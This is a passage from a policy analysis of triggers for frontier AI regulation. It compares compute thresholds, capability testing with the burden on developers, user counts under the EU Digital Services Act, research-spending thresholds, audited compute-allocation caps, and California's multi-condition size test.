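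The first-stage threshold should therefore be low. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on pre-training scale would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so that figure looks too high for a filter. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them, and a small company with a harmless model would have to run a set of tests, not a full safety programme. Large reinforcement-learning runs and major upgrades to a released model should also require new tests, however much compute they add to the total.

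The second stage gives a developer a reason to run weak tests, since a low score saves it money. The law can counter this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that models above the compute threshold face the stricter duties unless tests run or checked by an outsider rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic took this approach voluntarily when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. The developer would have to secure the model's weights before any test results came in, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

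If developers bear the burden of proof, dangerous capabilities will become harder to rule out as models improve, and eventually the tests may be unable to rule them out for any model above the compute threshold. Every such model would then carry the stricter duties, which would again depend only on compute. Regulators could delay this by paying for harder tests, which would probably cost far less than training the models.

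No law in force in December 2026 has the full two-stage design. The EU's comes closest, because models above its 10^25 threshold must be tested and weak benchmark results can release a model from the category. But even if a model passes every test for dangerous abilities, its developer keeps the same duties if the model is as capable as the best ones, and the developer chooses most of the tests. Changing that would require evaluators who can repeat a frontier laboratory's work, and the Commission has only a small evaluation unit.

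## Users, revenue and spending as the trigger

A regulator can count a service's users or read a company's accounts without the skilled evaluators and model access that a capability test requires. But these figures measure how widely people use a product or how large a company is, so they make good triggers only for harms that grow with usage or company size.

### User numbers

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, and Annex XIII includes reach among the criteria for designating models below 10^25 operations. The European Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there, or about one in 3,000 of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses. The presumption covers only the model's reach, and the Commission weighs it with the other criteria before designating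 a model. The annex also lists registered end users but sets no threshold for them.

The number of registered users can understate a model's reach. People who download an open-weight model may not register with anyone, and customers of an app built on a model usually register with the app's maker rather than the model's developer.

The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), relies much more on user numbers. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The owner must then assess and reduce the risks the service creates, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

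On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It designated Reddit and Roblox the same day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. All three companies had declared their own user numbers and have until January 2027 to comply. They must assess risks including illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

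OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the question is open. If the Commission decides it doesn't, the DSA's duties might not cover a conversation that worsens a user's mental illness when the model never searched the web.

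The online shop Zalando has already disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers, and the DSA covers only the outside sellers' part. The Commission counted more than 83 million users in 2023. Zalando estimated about 30 million from the outside sellers' share of sales, which would have kept it below the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the outside sellers' products, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). A company that cannot separate its users in this way therefore risks having all of them counted.

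Zalando also objected that its curated shop posed no "systemic risk" and that the law gave no clear way to count users, Courthouse News reported. The court answered that a marketplace of that size could help sellers of dangerous or illegal products reach a significant part of the population. The ruling was the first in a series of challenges, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok were contesting their supervision fees, RTÉ reported. A week after the Zalando ruling, the court annulled those fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. An AI law that relied on user numbers would need to settle the counting method in advance.

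User numbers are a suitable trigger for harms that add up over many individual uses. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000 and each user has ten conversations a month. With 45 million users, it gives such advice about 4,500 times a month, and with 10,000 users about once, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

A catastrophe could start with a single user, or with none outside the company. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach had never been released, so no user threshold would have covered it. Duties based on user numbers also take effect late. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, three years and nine months before the designation. That delay may be tolerable for harms that a company can correct as they appear, but not for the theft of a model's weights.

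### Research spending

A law can also apply to a company because of its size. California's revenue condition mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply, while research spending is a better sign of who is working at the frontier. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue for a spending trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They start from the premise that regulation's main task for now is to help governments and the public understand new risks. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would work against this, because a developer could avoid the law by not testing for them. A law that presumes danger until tests rule it out would remove much of the incentive not to test, though only for models that some other trigger had already selected.

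Their next premise is that training compute is a poor and worsening proxy for danger. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was probably well below 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at coding. Compute will also get harder to count. Lawmakers will have to decide whether customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning during it, and whether a large model's compute counts towards a small model's total if the large model discovers a better design for the small one. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models has since strengthened this premise.

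Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules on how people use AI as the main alternative. A user cannot detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and such rules can burden many harmless businesses. They argue that HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in important decisions, might have required a small firm to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

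Ball and Ramakrishnan's most persuasive premise is that many risks belong to the company and not to any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. But this premise supports company-wide duties more than it supports a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a compute threshold could also trigger those duties, and call that a sensible intermediate step.

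Their choice of spending as the trigger therefore depends largely on their claim that frontier companies change more slowly than the models they build. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. American law regulates medicines one product at a time, but it often regulates banks by size for a similar reason, since a bank's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That threshold matches the yearly figure in Anthropic's June framework and is about three times the spending rate in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier.

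A spending trigger also makes some duties easier to write. The law could require a covered company to report regularly on new abilities found in any of its models, and before any major decision likely to raise the risk. It would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

The main objection is that small firms can also build models that warrant regulation. At the prices projected earlier for December 2026, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $28 million. A laboratory that spends $300 million a year could pay for them with less than a tenth of its budget and remain far below the $1 billion threshold. The Arc Institute's biological models would also be exempt. Open-weight models widen the gap, because a covered company can release a model that thousands of uncovered groups then modify. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous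 models behind the frontier, although they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

Spending also needs a definition as careful as the one for compute. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years. It might report $3 billion in the first year, $600 million in each of the five years, or only the cost of the chip time that researchers used. The sample law does not specify a method, and the company would be above the spending threshold under the first and below it under the second. Casper and colleagues offer accounting rules for development costs, but designed them for individual AI systems, not for a company's annual total.

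A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

### Computing across the whole company

Logs of chip use may show what a company is working on more directly than its financial accounts do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing between uses. Its members want to slow AI development, and *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that delaying large training runs would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms in small experiments and then use them all at once in the next large run.

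In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the hours, the chip type and the person or customer responsible. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The table gives their two illustrations.

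| Use of the company's computing | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

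This measure doesn't depend on any single run. Ten training runs of 9 × 10^25 operations would each stay below the American threshold of 10^26, but all ten would count towards the company's share. The company would therefore gain nothing by splitting a run or stopping just short of the threshold.

However, a cap on the share of compute used for research lets larger companies do more research. A company with 500,000 chips like those in the first section's example performs about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year. A 15% cap would let it use 1.9 × 10^27 of them for research, enough for 19 training runs of 10^26 operations. A rival with 50,000 chips would break the cap if it used them all for research, even though it would use less research compute than the larger company. A law would therefore need a size condition to decide which companies the cap covers. A company could also double its permitted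 research by doubling its chips. An earlier proposal, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, would instead cap a company's total research compute. That would close the loophole, but regulators would have to update the cap as algorithms improve.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's full version includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, though they acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give. As a check, the company would publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be only 45%.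 In either case, readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an August proposal from the same group, avoids some of this judgement. It suggests requiring, for example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and publishing it would remove most of the benefit of passing off commercial research as safety work.

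According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can already verify the amount and allocation of compute or will be able to soon. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. They also list ways to cheat, including using compute that the company's own logs don't record.

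Limits on research also carry a risk. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that under an earlier plan from the same group, chips would accumulate while software didn't improve, so progress could be explosive if the agreement collapsed. The November cap faces a similar objection, because a company could quickly move chips from customers back to research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would shift resources only after automated AI research had passed a risk threshold. Under either approach, companies could build the logging and auditing first.

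### Combining several measures

Lawmakers can also combine measures. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

A proposed California ballot initiative lists many more. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would cover a company only if it does substantial frontier research in California, passes a size test and controls a system above a capability threshold. To pass the size test, a company must meet at least two of six conditions:

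- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from "AI-enabled" products or services;
- a system trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 staff working on AI.

The next table applies the size test to three invented companies, each with at least 100 AI staff in California.

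| Company | Conditions met | Size test | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up worth $12 billion, with $2 billion raised, $20 million in sales and a model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Valuation, capital, compute | Passes | Lighter duties |
| Software firm worth $9 billion, with $2 billion in AI revenue, 600 AI staff and a model of 9 × 10^25 | Revenue, staff | Passes | No duties |
| Supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales, 150 AI staff and a model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute, and perhaps revenue | Unclear | Full duties |

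The initiative would cover the first two companies more sensibly than SB 53 does, if their systems passed the capability threshold. It would also be harder to avoid, since a company would have to stay below at least five of the six lines. But several of the measures are vague. The supermarket's status depends on whether an algorithm that recommends products makes its online sales "AI-enabled". A private company's valuation may be months old or depend on one investor's optimism.

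The capability threshold is even less certain, because a new state commission would define it and could use test scores, compute or other measures. Until then, a system would qualify if it exceeded 10^26 operations, worked on its own for more than 48 hours, or passed licensing exams in three professions such as law and medicine. A system would be exempt if its developer had published the weights under an open licence, but the developer would have to assess the release beforehand.

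Covered companies would have to give notice before a "capability expansion", and the interim definition of that term also mixes measures. Gaining five million new California users in six months would count, as would a 20% improvement on any of several benchmarks, including MMLU. GPT-4.1 already scored 90.2% on MMLU, so even a perfect score would be an improvement of only 11%.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the covered companies, but did not know how many companies would be covered. The commission would publish a list of covered companies every year and let a company ask for a ruling on its status. That would settle many doubtful cases, but a fast-growing start-up could pass the size test between lists and would then have 60 days to register.
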